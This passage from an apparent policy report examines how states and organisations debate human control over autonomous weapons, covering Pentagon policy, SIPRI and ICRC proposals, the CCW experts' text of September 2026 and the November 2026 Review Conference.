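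Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle are exempt from the senior reviews, provided that they target objects and not people. This broadly describes Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes. Exempt weapons still need testing, training and clear displays. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

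Software that only proposes targets is outside the reviews too. Maven recommended the school in Minab as a target, but people approved it and the missiles flew to fixed coordinates, so no autonomous weapon was involved. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would extend the reviews to the stage where the Minab error went unnoticed. It would also make the reviewers' job much larger, because they would have to judge databases and staffing as well as weapons.

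The 2023 revision added a flowchart for officials and a working group to help programmes through the process, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Much depends on the word "appropriate", whose meaning American officials deliberately leave open. According to the Lieber Institute essay, they do so because a system that shoots down drones over a threatened base may need less human input at the time than a munition circling a city. That reasoning is sensible, but a constraint is easier to enforce when someone can tell that a weapon has broken it, and "appropriate" leaves that judgement to the reviewers' discretion.

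In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the policy within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July and warned that people routinely confuse the existing categories of weapon. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* disclosed that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine envisages a move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts actions and a person monitors them. In Baum and Laux's terms, the person would go from being a gate to being a switch. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine and the reply can both be true, since the official was describing current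 practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

### Limits on the weapon, its setting and its supervision

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) offered a more concrete scheme in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They proposed that armed forces combine three kinds of measure:

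- **Limits on the weapon** restrict its targets, the time and area in which it operates, and what it does if something fails.
- **Limits on the setting** keep the weapon away from civilians, or keep civilians away from it with warnings, barriers and exclusion zones.
- **Human supervision** lets someone watch the weapon and step in.

The right mix of control measures depends on the circumstances, because one kind of measure can make up for the weakness of another. If an enemy jams the radio link, operators can't supervise the weapon, and control depends more on the limits on time and area. In Ashby's terms, these limits reduce the variety of situations the weapon can encounter, and supervision adds possible responses.

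One such measure limits the number of targets a weapon may attack before a person has to decide whether it should continue. Suppose a software fault makes a weapon misidentify buses as missile launchers in low sunlight. It could hit 20 buses before that decision if the limit were 20, but only three if the limit were three. The lower limit shortens the time before a controller gets feedback, although it doesn't make the weapon more accurate. It helps only if the controller can find out what the weapon has hit.

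The ICRC has since argued for stricter limits on targets. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank is a military object whatever it is doing, whereas a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers. If a weapon works from a description of its targets, a description of a tank is therefore less likely to go out of date during the attack.

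### The experts' text of September 2026

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023 the member states gave a group of experts three years to formulate "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted its report, a non-binding text, on the night of 4 September 2026.

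The definition distinguishes a target that people choose from one that they only describe. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Hours before adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained how the group understood an exception for a "specific group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript, the exception applies when the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined the group, such as a particular formation of vehicles. If they have only set a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon.

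Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises the main measures for human judgement and control listed in the July draft. The last three columns of this table are an interpretation of what each measure would require in practice.

| Measure in the July draft | Who would enforce it | What they would need to know | What they could stop |
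|---|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command | Commanders | Whether the attack would be lawful and ethically acceptable | The use of the weapon |
| Limits on targets, time, area, scale and number of attacks | Planners, then the weapon's software | Where civilians are and what the weapon can recognise | Attacks outside the limits |
| Only a person may change the targets or mission | Designers and operators | Whether the situation has changed | The weapon widening its own task |
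| A means of deactivating the weapon | The operator | What the weapon is doing now | The attack, if a signal gets through |

States disagreed about whether these measures were duties or suggestions. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September talks, records the arguments. The ICRC considered all the measures necessary and said they were already framed in general terms, since the draft set no maximum area or duration. Israel called them practical tools that states might use in some circumstances, and wanted to add the words "where appropriate". Pakistan said they were not a menu from which states could choose. Norway liked the chair's introductory wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This wording helped states reach agreement but left them free to disagree later about what they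 had accepted.

States also disagreed over the chair's decision to change "human judgement and control" in the July draft to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase suggested that people must control the system continuously. Britain argued that human mechanisms were only part of the controls that keep a weapon within the law. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" might suggest a machine controlling itself.

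Britain's point holds for safe control, since a limit in software can keep a weapon inside an area without anyone acting at the time. Pakistan was more concerned with answerable control, and only the people who set the limit can answer for it.

The group made further cuts in its final days. On 3 September the chair told delegates that he had removed a paragraph because some would not accept "shall", while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria regretted the loss of that paragraph, which had covered manufacturing, according to the United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text also lacks the references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and some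 others for weakening the text, but welcomes the statement that compliance with humanitarian law, the law governing armed conflict, requires human control and judgement.

The loss of "predictability" and "traceability" matters most for control. A commander cannot have an accurate process model of a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, and investigators need traceable decisions to establish who was responsible. The predictability requirement partly survives. Presenting the report the following week, in den Bosch said it required that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. His speech is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting for the November conference.

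Türkiye joined the consensus only after putting its own interpretation of the text on record. It understood "must" to refer to states' existing obligations, and "control and human judgment" to set no new legal standard. It also said that the text should not become a step towards a binding treaty. Austria, by contrast, wanted to use the text as the basis for treaty negotiations, although it thought the result was well below its expectations.

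### Before the attack or during it

In the September talks, even strong supporters of human control did not insist that a person steer the weapon throughout its flight. The ICRC said that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Norway and Pakistan also accepted indirect control, but they disagreed with Israel about what people must still be able to do after activation.

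One draft allowed people to control a weapon directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that its use will comply with the law. Norway objected that this seemed to treat one decision before activation as sufficient. Attackers have a legal duty to take constant care to spare civilians, and Norway argued that this duty can require them to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a commander could satisfy the draft by making a judgement in good faith, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. Israel was concerned that the draft might instead require a human decision for each use, even when people had already exercised judgement through the weapon's design, settings and mission plan.

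Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon system's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond. Norway said that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, someone must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. It did not read the Irish wording as a demand for constant control.

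Singapore's example combines two periods. One interception may last seconds, which is too short for anyone to reconsider it. But the battery may stay switched on for weeks, and between attacks its crew can change the mode, narrow the target criteria or shut it down. Patriot commanders had more than a week between the loss of the Tornado and the loss of the F/A-18, and in that time they changed how the launchers operated, though this did not prevent the second loss. Ireland's proposal is therefore workable if "operation" means the whole period of use, but not if it means every second of every interception.

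*Redefining Human Control* (2018), a study by Larry Lewis for the American research organisation CNA, argues that human control should extend beyond the final decision to fire. Lewis, the former adviser who commented on the Minab strike, drew on real operations in which people decided to fire and still killed civilians or friendly forces. He concluded that having a person pull the trigger does not by itself protect civilians, and that armed forces should instead build a safety net across the whole targeting process, including better intelligence and checks on who is near the target. The civilian-harm reviews that the Pentagon later cut back were controls of this kind.

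Reports from Gaza support Lewis's doubts about final approval. The Lieber Institute essay relays accounts that operators spent about 20 seconds on each person proposed by an Israeli system called Lavender, which had a reported error rate of 10 per cent. Israel's military has denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. If the accounts are right, a person approved every strike but had little chance to catch a mistake. The accounts also show that earlier controls can be bad, since commanders had reportedly accepted the error rate in advance, along with as many as 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one low-ranking fighter.

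The main reply to Lewis is that earlier controls cannot take account of facts that arise later. Lewis's evidence shows that a decision at the time of attack is not enough, but not that it is unnecessary. Records of civilian casualties are also a poor guide to how often such decisions help, because when a pilot notices children near a target and holds fire, there are no casualties to record. A fair comparison would need records of attacks that people called off.

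Limits set in advance and the ability to recall a weapon are both worth requiring when an attack lasts long enough for the facts to change. If an armed force expects jamming and cannot promise to recall a weapon, the limits have to be tighter. Suppose planners think their picture of a road will stay reliable for ten minutes. If the latest image is four minutes old at launch and the flight takes three minutes, the weapon should search for no more than three minutes. A longer search would need either a working communications link or a place where civilians are very unlikely to appear.

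### The Review Conference of November 2026

The United States has long argued that new rules could sacrifice benefits as well as prevent harm. *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a US statement to the experts, said that the technology can help forces comply with humanitarian law and that using such opportunities may matter as much as reducing risks. In March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By September the disagreement had narrowed, and Pakistan welcomed an American suggestion that people should carry out their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. For Pakistan, the remaining difference was whether careful conduct was enough or people also needed the ability to act.

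Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with humanitarian law, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Under Russia's approach, the country using a weapon would also set the standard for controlling it. A binding protocol would add an obligation owed to other states, although the CCW has no inspectors to check what software a weapon contains.

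Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots jointly called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, 2026). They argued that without such a mandate, further discussion would stall while armed forces deployed the weapons. Brazil, Austria and five other states formally proposed treaty negotiations.

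The conference ran from 16 November until early on 21 November. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead.

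The experts now have two years to work on it and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty and pointed to a resolution that 163 states had supported at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October. That majority cannot force a decision in the CCW, where any state that refused to "negotiate" in 2026 will be able to block a binding protocol in 2028.
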